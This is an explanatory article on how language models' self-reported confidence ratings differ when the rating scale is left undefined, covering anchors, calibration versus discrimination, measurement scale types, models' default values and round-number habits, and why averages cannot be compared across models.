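# Comparing language models' self-reported confidence ratings when the scale is undefined

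## What a confidence rating is and what an anchor adds

A confidence rating is the value a language model writes, on an ordered scale such as 1 to 10, when asked how sure it is of an answer it has just given. Researchers collect these ratings because doing so takes only one extra line in the prompt and needs no access to the model's internals. They have used the ratings to compare models, to decide which answers to recheck, and to weight votes when several answers to one question disagree.

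Requests for a confidence rating often give the range of the scale but don't define what the numbers mean. An anchor is a stated definition of a scale value, such as 10 meaning certainty, and a scale with no anchors is unanchored. On an unanchored scale, two models that are equally sure of an answer may rate it 9 and 7, and both ratings fit the request. The ratings can still be informative, because each model may give higher numbers to answers that are more often right.

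### A rating is generated text

Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Large Language Models*, asked for confidence ratings in a typical way. In March 2025 they gave four systems, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, 237 multiple-choice questions from the Chinese nurse licensing examination. Each system explained the options and chose one, and the researchers added a line such as "Please rate your confidence in the answer on a scale of 1-10". That wording does not define 1, 10 or the numbers between them.

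A model produces the "8" in its reply by the same process that produced the answer. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the program picks a token from that distribution. The answer's tokens therefore have their own probabilities, which are separate from the written 8. The rating has a probability too, and someone who has only the written ratings can't see either kind. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a method that reads the probability the model assigns to each possible reply from 0% to 100%.

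Token probability is a separate measurement from the confidence rating, and it is sensitive to the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed, changed only the text before it, and computed an average probability for the answer's tokens. Across five open models and four sets of questions, this score averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers by this score also changed. These results give a reason to doubt that token probability is the real confidence and the rating a poor copy of it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also warns that either signal can be trustworthy in a model where the other is not.

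### Four degrees of definition

Requests for a rating differ in how much they define. The least defined ask only for a number, as in the nursing study. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses a request for "a confidence score between 0 and 100", and one prompt in *BAS* (2026) leaves a blank for a "number between 0 and 1". The 0-to-1 range alone does not make the second rating a probability, though it looks like one because probabilities have the same range.

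The next degree of anchoring labels the two ends of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, told models that the lowest number means "no confidence" and the highest "absolute certainty". End labels fix the direction of the scale, but they don't define the values in between, such as 70. The prompt in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) shows why direction matters. It asks for the "uncertainty" of an answer, so without the labels a reader could take 100 to mean very unsure, when it means "definitely certain".

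A request can also describe every level. In one experiment in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), the model chose between "very confident", "moderately confident" and "uncertain". Two models may still use different thresholds for moderate confidence, and some designers prevent this by adding numbers. *ConfTuner* (2025), a paper on training models to state their confidence, includes a prompt in which "High" covers 66% to 100% and "Low" means that the model suspects errors. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has ten named classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a probability range 0.1 wide.

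A confidence rating is most fully defined when the prompt asks for a probability of being correct. Kim and Kang's prompt asked for a best guess and "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)". The wording matters more than the numerals. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) requests the probability on a 0–1 scale, in percent, and from 0 to 10. An 8 on the 0–10 scale means 0.8 because the prompt defines it as a probability, but an 8 in the nursing study can't be read that way. Other prompts combine a full definition with a looser one. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) ties a 0–100 number to the likelihood of being correct but also describes 70 as "moderately confident", which gives the number two definitions that may not agree.

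Only a stated probability can be checked directly against outcomes. If a model writes 0.8 on two hundred answers, about 160 of them should be right; if only 110 are, the ratings were too high. Probability bands allow a coarser version of the same check. For a bare 8, counting the right answers is still useful, but no count could contradict the rating, because an 8 doesn't specify what share should be right. Dividing the rating by ten and treating the result as a probability defines it only after the fact. Boie and colleagues treated their 0–100 scores as probabilities in this way and ranked six models by how closely the scores matched accuracy, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 first and GPT-4o last. They cautioned that the differences may partly reflect how each model uses the scale. That caution would matter more on a bare scale, where even the endpoints would be undefined.

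An anchor gives a model a standard for its confidence ratings, but the model may not follow it. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of children's wrist X-rays, the prompt included a rubric for the confidence score, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro returned 90 for 99.4% of the images. Newer models show a milder version of this problem. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which covers 200 cases of oral disease, the prompt gave a range for each of three confidence levels. Claude Opus 4.7 used the lowest level 18 times, and Gemini Pro 3 never used it. Stating the ranges at least lets a researcher find out which model departed from them.

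Most of the published evidence concerns scales from 0 to 100 or 0 to 1 with labelled ends or a probability meaning. Dai and Wang varied the range and fineness of the scale but kept the same end labels. Some medical examination studies ask for a 1–10 rating, including the nursing study and an earlier radiology test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) describe in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. Few researchers have put the same questions to the same models with and without definitions. *Calibration Is Not Enough* makes a similar comparison, using prompts that ask for a "probability", a "confidence" and a "certainty". Larger models' ratings correlated better across these prompts, but a correlation can stay high even when every rating rises by ten points. The case about bare scales therefore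 rests partly on the inference that if models diverge when the ends have labels, they will have less to agree on without them. This seems likely, but models trained on similar text may share an unstated convention for what 8 out of 10 means, and only a direct comparison would settle the question.

### Calibration and discrimination

Ratings can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the share of answers that are correct. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate a model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

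Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. The first rates every answer 0.7. Its calibration is perfect, since seven in ten were correct, but its ratings don't help find the three errors. The second rates its seven correct answers 0.99 and its three wrong ones 0.95. Its discrimination is perfect, since discarding the answers rated 0.95 removes exactly the errors, but its calibration is poor, since none of those answers was right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes this contrast as the difference between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong.

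Real signals can also be about equally well calibrated but differ in how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with a measure of consensus and a signal from inside the model. Their calibration errors were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but the consensus measure had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy varied far more between its high and low values. The pooled calibration figures are based on different questions for each signal, so the near-tie is less exact than it seems. A signal that discriminates poorly is less useful even when it is well calibrated. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, using a calibrated signal with middling discrimination to reduce the error rate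 from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers.

If the second imaginary model had written 10 and 9 on a scale without anchors, its discrimination would be unchanged, because discrimination depends only on the order of the ratings. But its calibration would be undefined until someone decided what probability a 9 stands for.

### What survives when the numbers change

The psychologist S. S. Stevens supplied the usual vocabulary for this in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which classifies scales by which replacements of their numbers leave them still serving their purpose. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values carries meaning, so they can be replaced by any others that keep the same order. Stevens's standard example is the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the distances between values also carry meaning.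 A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero as well. The table applies each rule to the values 2, 4 and 8.

| Scale | Permitted relabelling | 2, 4, 8 may become | What stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | 1, 5, 6 | 8 is above 4, and 4 above 2 |
| Interval | multiply by a positive constant, add any constant | 14, 18, 26 | the upper gap is twice the lower |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive constant | 20, 40, 80 | the last value is four times the first |

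A confidence rating without an anchor is ordinal at best, because nothing in the request makes the step from 6 to 7 equal to the step from 9 to 10. Even the order is an assumption about the model. If it used 7 and 8 interchangeably, swapping them would lose nothing, and the scale would not be ordinal by Stevens's test. A stated probability is at the other extreme, because even adding 0.1 to every value would change claims that can be tested against outcomes. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, point out that percentages fit none of Stevens's scale types neatly, because they are bounded at both ends and cannot be shifted even by a constant.

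Stevens concluded that, strictly speaking, means and standard deviations should not be used with ordinal scales, although he conceded that psychologists often got fruitful results from them. Statisticians have disputed the rule ever since, and Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traces much of the dispute to rival theories of what measurement is. Velleman and Wilkinson retell the best-known objection, a 1953 story by Frederic Lord in which a statistician averages the numbers on football shirts to test a complaint that first-year students were given low ones. The average answers that complaint, so on this view whether a statistic makes sense depends on the question. The objection is sound, but it does little to justify using mean confidence ratings to compare how sure models are. The means show which model writes larger numbers. Inferring which model is surer also requires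 a link between number and certainty that holds across models, which a request for a rating on an undefined scale does not provide.

### Order, level and gap

Suppose model A rates its confidence in its answers to two questions as 9 and 6, and model B rates its own as 7 and 5. An order claim compares answers from one model; for example, A is more confident in its first answer than in its second. A level claim compares confidence levels between models; for example, A is more confident in its first answer than B is. A gap claim compares the sizes of differences; for example, A's confidence falls more than B's from the first question to the second. If B had rated its first answer 10 instead of 7, the level and gap claims would reverse, but the order claims would still hold for both models.

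Level and gap claims are common in comparison tables. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, listed mean confidence for twelve models and concluded that weaker models tend to be more confident. They also compared how far confidence fell on wrong answers and singled out GPT-4o for a gap of 5.4 points, although their table shows a gap of 5.9 for Llama-3-70B. The models had to divide 100% among the answer options, which is close to stating a probability, so the comparison is better supported than it would be with a bare scale. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, similarly compared 0–100% confidence scores on ECGs. ChatGPT 5.2 averaged 75.1 when right and 72.7 when wrong, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 93.9 and 92.7. Applying the same cutoff to every model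 is also a level claim. Xu and colleagues counted any rating of 8 or more as high confidence for all four systems, so a model that habitually writes 8 where another writes 7 looks overconfident for that reason alone.

Routing, or sending each question to one of several models, can use either the order of confidence ratings or their level. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a small model marks students' work and passes the items on which it states low confidence to a larger model. If the cutoff is fitted to that small model, the order of its ratings is enough. A router that picks whichever model reports the higher number relies on the level of the ratings for every question. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, reports that self-reported confidence matched correctness poorly in one set of experiments.

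Weighting votes by confidence assumes that ratings show how far apart confidence levels are, as well as their order, even within one model. The voting experiment in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge* gave "very confident" a weight of 3 and "uncertain" a weight of 1, so one very confident vote counted as much as three uncertain ones. This weighting beat a plain majority vote on eight classification tasks, and weights from a 0–10 score did better still, but all sixteen votes on each item came from a single model, gpt-4.1-nano. Combining votes from several models also requires a given rating to mean the same level of confidence in each model. The system in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) deals with this by fitting each model's scores to its record of correct answers before combining them.

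In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 761 assignments in March 2026 and give a confidence rating with each mark. They judged the ratings uninformative and did not use them. To average the three models' marks, they weighted each model's marks by its accuracy on a separate set of assignments that staff had already marked, so a model could not gain influence by reporting higher confidence.

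## How differently models use the same scale

Before comparing ratings from several models, it helps to tabulate how often each model gave each rating. An average doesn't show whether a model used many different values or wrote 9 almost every time.

### A table for each model

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and rates its confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, with no definition of the numbers. The results might look like this:

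| Rating | Answers | Share | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 12% | 23 | 96% |
| 9 | 120 | 60% | 102 | 85% |
| 8 | 46 | 23% | 32 | 70% |
| 7 | 6 | 3% | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 2% | 3 | 75% |

The model gave a rating of 9 for 60% of its answers. A rating that a model gives this often is a default value. The three most frequent values cover 95% of the ratings, so the model in effect used a three-point scale, although the prompt offered ten points.

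The model used five distinct values, but a single stray reply can raise that count, and asking more questions tends to raise it too. Entropy is a steadier measure of variety because rarely used values add little to it. It is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all the values, where p is each value's share of the ratings. Entropy is 0 bits if every rating is the same and 3.32 bits if the model uses all ten values equally often. Here it is 1.56 bits, which is about as varied as using three values equally often (2^1.56 ≈ 3).

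Accuracy at each value is the only column that requires the correct answers, and it shows whether higher ratings go with higher accuracy. In this example, accuracy rises from 70% at a rating of 8 to 96% at 10. If it had been 85% at 8, 9 and 10, the ratings would still vary but would not help anyone find the errors. The 75% at a rating of 5 comes from four answers, too few to interpret.

None of these figures depends on the distance between two ratings, so they suit a scale without anchors.

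Replies without a usable rating need a row of their own. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) found that small models' ratings were missing or unreadable for 18.8% of correct answers but only 10.1% of wrong ones, so leaving those replies out would distort the accuracy figures. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of stated probabilities on four-option questions, assigned 25% to every refusal. That is a sensible scoring rule, but an inspection table that used it would show a default value that the model never wrote.

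### Default values on the 0–100 scale

Dai and Wang published most of these figures for six models from 2025 and early 2026. They used 3,136 questions from MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The scale ran from 0 to 100 with labelled ends, and the temperature was 0, so the models always picked the most probable token. The table shows averages over the three question sets.

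| Model | Most frequent value (share) | Top three values | Distinct values | Accuracy at most frequent value | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 85% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 79% | 78% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 79% | 76% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 76% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 83% | 79% |
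| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 71% | 68% |

Every model left most of the 101 values unused, and three values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of each model's ratings. The models also differed in their usual ratings. A 90 was ordinary for either LLaMA-4 model but below the usual rating from Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a model gave its usual rating, its accuracy was only one to four points above its overall accuracy, so that rating did little to identify the better answers.

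The accuracies at the default values are not directly comparable between models, because they come from different questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions it rated 100, and GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of those it rated 95. But Gemini gave its default to over two-thirds of the questions and GPT-5.2 to fewer than half, so Gemini's group may have included harder ones. A fair comparison would use only the questions that Gemini rated 100 and GPT-5.2 rated 95.

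The ratings followed the stated scale only loosely when the range changed. On a scale from 60 to 100, the prompt defined 60 as no confidence at all. A model that adapted would have spread its ratings over about the same fraction of the new range as of the old one. But the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings went from covering 12.4% of the range to 7.2%, or from about 12 points to 3. For Qwen3-30B, the fraction fell from 7.8% to 3.1%, which is little more than one point on the new scale.

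When the scale ran from 3 to 38, between 8.6% (GPT-5.2) and 21.2% (Qwen3-30B) of ratings fell outside it by more than 5% of its width. Multiples of five still made up 58% to 68% of ratings, though they are only 7 of the 36 permitted values.

Dai and Wang got the best results with a 0–20 scale. They scored each scale with an efficiency ratio based on meta-d', a disputed measure of how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over the six models and an older one, Llama 3 8B, the ratio was 0.82 on the 0–20 scale, 0.77 on 0–10 (the tested range closest to the common 1–10 scale), 0.76 on 0–100 and 0.70 on 0–5. The models' accuracy barely changed between scales, so the gain came from the ratings.

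Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent with each other, however. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher rating than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. But the published shares and accuracies imply that Gemini gave about 60% of its wrong answers a rating of 100. A correct answer can at best tie with those, so the AUROC can't be much above 0.65. The published entropies are also too low for the shares. Gemini's shares imply at least 1.16 bits, but the paper reports 0.95. An accidental use of natural logarithms might explain the difference.

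It is also odd that, for all six models, the gap between the default value and its accuracy grows by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K and by another four to TruthfulQA. The GSM8K accuracies, 62% to 78%, are surprisingly low for models of this generation on grade-school problems. The advantage of the 0–20 scale therefore needs replication before anyone relies on it. The finding that models use few values is better supported, because other researchers have found the same with other models.

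### When ratings are too uniform to use

If a model rates every answer the same, its ratings can't put the answers in order. If the ratings vary, the amount of order lost depends on how often correct and wrong answers share a value. For example, if a model gives a 9 to 90% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones, and each correct answer is paired with each wrong one, 81% of the pairs tie at 9. The ratings can then order at most 19% of the pairs. If the model gives a 9 to only 60% of each group, 36% of the pairs tie there. Ratings can therefore be useful even when a model has a default value, as long as enough answers get other values. The number of those answers also matters. If 97% of 500 ratings are identical, any conclusion about order depends on the other 15 answers.

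Small models can give nearly the same rating to every answer. In April 2026 Cacioli tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 524 trivia questions, asking for confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a rating below 50. AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separate correct answers from incorrect ones, ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, so the few lower ratings were somewhat informative. Cacioli still judged all seven sets of ratings unusable, because a system can't act on a signal that is identical for nearly every input.

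That judgment came from a validity screen, which checks before any other analysis whether ratings vary enough with correctness to be worth interpreting. Clinical psychologists screen personality questionnaires in a similar way to catch people who give the same answer to every question. Cacioli's first rule rejects a model's ratings if they have fewer than three distinct values or if more than 95% fall on the same side of 50%.

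The second half of the rule makes sense for percentages but not for a scale without anchors. A model that spread its ratings evenly from 6 to 10 would fail, even if its accuracy rose with each step. Renumbering those five levels to span 1 to 10 would let it pass. Counting tied pairs avoids this problem, because renumbering doesn't create or remove ties.

Cacioli's *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) applies a related screen to 20 models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. After each answer, the models chose whether to keep or withdraw it and, separately, whether to bet that it was right, instead of giving a graded rating. A model failed if, for example, it kept at least 95% of its wrong answers or withdrew correct answers more often than wrong ones. Four models failed (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B), and two more received a warning.

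Passing the screen is weak evidence that a signal is useful. In a simulation, a program that randomly kept 80% of its answers passed. Among the 16 real models that did not fail outright, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right averaged only 0.18.

Whether a model fails also depends on the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on the keep-or-withdraw choice, but a preview version of it tied for first among 15 models in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test. That test used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). The screen therefore has to use the same prompt and the same kind of questions as the ratings to be analysed.

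A model that gives nearly the same rating to every answer can still have information about its errors. In Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B gave its highest ratings to 97.7% of answers, and the ratings had an AUROC of 0.55. A measure computed from the same model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.70.

### Equal accuracy, unequal ratings

Two models can both use a wide range of values and still differ in how high their ratings are. Those levels are hard to compare because the models usually also differ in accuracy, and a more accurate model has good reason to give higher ratings. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) largely removed this difficulty in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* with a test called LifeEval.

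Each LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability that the guess is that close. A model's score is the average of these actual probabilities over about 800 questions, and the best possible guesses would score 56.8%.

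Ten of the eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, so their guesses were about equally good. Their mean stated probabilities ranged from 49.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.8% for Claude Haiku 3. The models used the scale differently even though the prompt fully defined the number as a probability.

Claude Haiku 3 may have been more confident in its guesses, or it may just have written higher numbers for the same level of confidence. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but on a probability scale the ratings are too high either way. If the models disagreed in the same way on an undefined 1–10 scale, there would be no way to tell which one was wrong.

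Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 differed in how their ratings responded to difficulty as well as in their usual level. Haiku's mean rating was about 27 points above its score, but subtracting a fixed amount would not correct its ratings, because the error was much larger on hard questions than on easy ones. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A value of 1 on this measure means that the stated probability doesn't fall at all as questions get harder. Haiku's value was 0.996, while DeepSeek-R1's was 0.053, so DeepSeek-R1's ratings followed difficulty closely.

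Models from mid-2026 also differ in how high their ratings are. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked for confidence scores from 0 to 100 in a chart-reading quiz with only 34 questions, each in three variants. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both answered 97.1% of the items correctly, but their mean ratings were 97.9 and 89.3. In a harder task with financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers 90 or higher when it received only the relevant files, while Claude Fable 5 rated 26 of its 123 below 90. The automatic grader marked 82.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers correct, which is probably somewhat too low because it rejected some right answers for their format.

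The order of the two models reversed in Lee's *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which had six models match three short texts to the ages and sexes of their writers. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence was 62.4, the lowest of the six, and Claude Fable 5's was 67.7. Fable 5 was also more accurate on this task, so a real difference in certainty may explain part of the change. Even so, a correction based on GPT-5.6 Sol's higher ratings in the chart quiz would not work for every task.

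Lee concluded that a rating predicts which model gave it far better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The six models' mean ratings ranged over 26 points, while the standard deviation within each model was between 5 and 13 points. DeepSeek V4 had a mean of 88.0 and the lowest accuracy when the texts came without context. The contrast is real but probably exaggerated, because the models rated the same three texts repeatedly, and a wider range of questions would probably make each model's ratings vary more.

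### Why models use the scale differently

Models have a well-established preference for round numbers. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five made up 89% to 97% of the ratings in Dai and Wang's tests. With more random sampling (temperature 1), GPT-5.2 still gave a multiple of five 88% of the time on MMLU, so the preference is not a side effect of always picking the most probable token. In two open models, multiples of five also accounted for more than 92% of the probability among the most likely numbers.

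Dai and Wang attribute this to how often round numbers appear in training text, which is plausible, but they did not measure the training text. Michael and colleagues point out that people also round their confidence, so models may have learned the habit from human confidence estimates in particular. The habit also varies by model. On LifeEval, four models gave only multiples of five, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 18% of the time.

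A tendency to give round numbers can explain why a model uses few values, but not why one model mostly gives 90 and another 100, since both are round. That difference must come from something that varies between models, probably their training.

Instruction tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it further on instructions and good replies. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, compares the ratings of 30 open models, some base and some instruction-tuned, on a 0–10 scale with defined ends. The tuned models generally gave higher ratings and had a higher calibration error (0.287, against 0.191 for the base models).

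Some of the difference between the base and tuned models may come from their prompts. The base models saw two worked examples with sample ratings, while the tuned models received formatting instructions instead. The same study found that when the examples all had the same rating, the model's own ratings tended to bunch together. The base models also had default values, with the smaller ones often giving 8 or 10. The researchers describe their analysis as diagnostic and make no causal claim.

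Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B gives more direct evidence that training can change how a model uses the scale. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model and set a target rating based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. About 85% of the questions had one of these two targets. After training on the targets, the model rated 494 of 1,000 new answers at 5% and 498 at 95%. It was right on 77% of the answers it rated 95% and on 22% of those it rated 5%.

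A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. An earlier version of the training left out questions that the model usually got wrong, and almost all of the model's ratings stayed at the top of the scale. The mix of ratings in the training data therefore strongly affected the mix of ratings the model gave. These results come from one small model, and the successful version of the training was not part of the registered plan. They also don't show what produced the default values of commercial models, whose training data are not public.

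**Reasoning before rating.** Some models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. On LifeEval, the five models sold as reasoning models stated a mean probability of 53.5%, close to their mean score of 54.2%. The other six stated a mean of 66.5% and scored 52.8%. The reasoning models gave multiples of five 61% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. Reasoning may not explain these differences, because the groups also differed in size, age and developer, and Michael and colleagues asked both to think step by step. Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, gave multiples of five 98.8% of the time, so reasoning does not reliably produce finer-grained ratings.

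Within a single model, longer reasoning can go with lower confidence ratings. In a small version of DeepSeek-R1, Cacioli found a rank correlation of −0.41 between reasoning length and rating, and −0.36 after adjusting for question difficulty. The adjustment may be incomplete, in which case the simplest explanation is that hard questions take more reasoning and deserve lower ratings.

Reasoning pushes different models in different directions. In Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw test, Qwen 80B Think kept 97% of its wrong answers, while DeepSeek-R1 withdrew most of its correct ones. On 37% of the questions it got right, DeepSeek-R1 withdrew its answer but also bet that the answer was correct. Those choices contradict each other, so its withdrawals may not have expressed low confidence.

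In a cleaner test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues varied only GPT-5's reasoning effort. Its Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then changed little at high effort, where it was 0.121. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so the ratings may have changed less than these figures suggest. Until someone separates the two effects, it is safest to treat one model at two effort settings as two raters and give each its own inspection table.

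## Why averages and gaps cannot be compared across models

A language model's rating depends on how sure it is and on how sure it has to be before it gives a higher number. A cut-point model separates the two by assuming that each rating reflects a hidden certainty and the language model's own cut-points. Language model m has cut-points c(m,1), c(m,2) and so on, in rising order, and gives an answer the rating k when its hidden certainty lies between c(m,k−1) and c(m,k). It gives the lowest rating below the first cut-point and the highest rating above the last.

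Real ratings are messier than this simplified case. A model may rate the same answer 8 on one run and 9 on the next, and its ratings may not reflect any single quantity. The simplification makes averages easier to compare, but the comparison still fails.

Averages and gaps cannot be compared across models because we don't know where each model's cut-points lie or how far apart the levels are. Even if every model had the same cut-points, the step from 2 to 3 might cover far more certainty than the step from 4 to 5.

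### Different cut-points

Suppose models P and Q answer the same ten questions with the same hidden certainty, which is 5 on the first question, 15 on the second, and so on up to 95. P's cut-points are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and Q's are 10, 20, 30 and 50.

| Hidden certainty | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
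| Model Q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.9 |

Q's mean rating is 0.9 higher than P's, although Q is no surer of any answer. The ratings alone can't show this. A model with P's cut-points would produce exactly Q's ratings if its hidden certainty were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 75 on the first five questions and above 80 on the rest, and that model would be surer than P. Asking more questions would not distinguish the two explanations, because a change in the cut-points can always have the same effect on the ratings as a change in certainty. Checking the answers for accuracy would not distinguish them either, since two equally accurate models can differ in how sure they are.

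Gaps can't be compared across models either, for the same reason. Between the questions at 5 and 35, P's rating rises by one point and Q's by three. Between those at 55 and 95, P's rises by two and Q's stays the same. Now suppose that, among the last five answers, both models got the ones at 55 and 65 wrong and the other three right. P's mean rating would be 4.7 when right and 3.5 when wrong, while Q's would be 5 in both cases. Q's ratings are therefore useless for finding those two errors, but they don't show that Q was less aware of them, because its hidden certainty fell exactly as much as P's.

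### Unknown spacing

Suppose that models A and B have the same cut-points. A gives 40% of its answers a rating of 1 and the other 60% a rating of 5, for a mean of 3.4. B gives every answer a 3, for a mean of 3.0, so A seems more confident on average.

That conclusion assumes the four steps between levels are equal. If the lower steps cover more certainty than the upper ones, the labels 1, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5 might fit the five levels better. With those labels, A's mean is still 3.4, but B's is now 4.0, so B has the higher mean. Both sets of labels keep the levels in order, and a request that doesn't define the numbers gives no reason to prefer either set.

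Some rankings stay the same under every such relabelling. Comparing cumulative distributions, which show the share of each model's ratings at or below each level, identifies these rankings. The table adds a model C, which gives 20% of its answers a rating of 3 and the other 80% a rating of 5.

| Share of ratings at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
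| Model B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Model C | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

B's mean rating minus A's is a weighted sum. Each term is the share of A's ratings at or below a level minus the share of B's, multiplied by the size of the step up to the next level. If every step is 1, the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.4, so A's mean is higher by 0.4. If the steps are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.6, so B's mean is higher by 0.6.

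Relabelling changes the sizes of the steps between levels but never makes one negative. The ranking of two means can therefore reverse only if their cumulative distributions cross, so that one model has the larger share of ratings at or below some levels and the smaller share at or below others. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) proves this rule and extends it to regression coefficients. The cumulative distributions of A and B cross between levels 2 and 3. C's cumulative share is never above A's or B's, so C has the higher mean under any labels that keep the order.

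This rule guarantees the order of the models' ratings, but not quite the order of their certainty. Answers with the same rating can differ in hidden certainty, so C's fives might all lie just above the top cut-point while A's lie far above it. To rule out the possibility that A is more certain than C, C would have to stay ahead even if each of its ratings dropped by one level and A's did not change. C fails this test because its fives would become fours while 60% of A's ratings would still be fives.

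Language models could pass this stricter test more easily than people, because many models use only a few values. A model that writes only 9 and 10 passes when compared with one that writes only 5 to 8. But the test assumes that the two models have the same cut-points, and very different cut-points would also produce ratings that hardly overlap.

### Measurement invariance

The condition that would remove the problem of different cut-points is called measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give a definition from the psychometrician William Meredith. For confidence ratings it becomes

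P(rating ≤ k | certainty = c, model = m) = P(rating ≤ k | certainty = c)

for every level k, every certainty c and every model m. In words, once the hidden certainty is fixed, knowing which model gave the rating doesn't change the chance of any value. P and Q violate this, since at a certainty of 35 P always writes 2 and Q always writes 4.

Comparing models' tables of ratings cannot show whether invariance holds. The tables can be very different even if it does, because some models may really be surer than others, and they can be identical without it if a difference in certainty happens to cancel a difference in cut-points. Invariance also doesn't determine the spacing between ratings. A and B satisfied it, and relabelling still reversed the order of their means.

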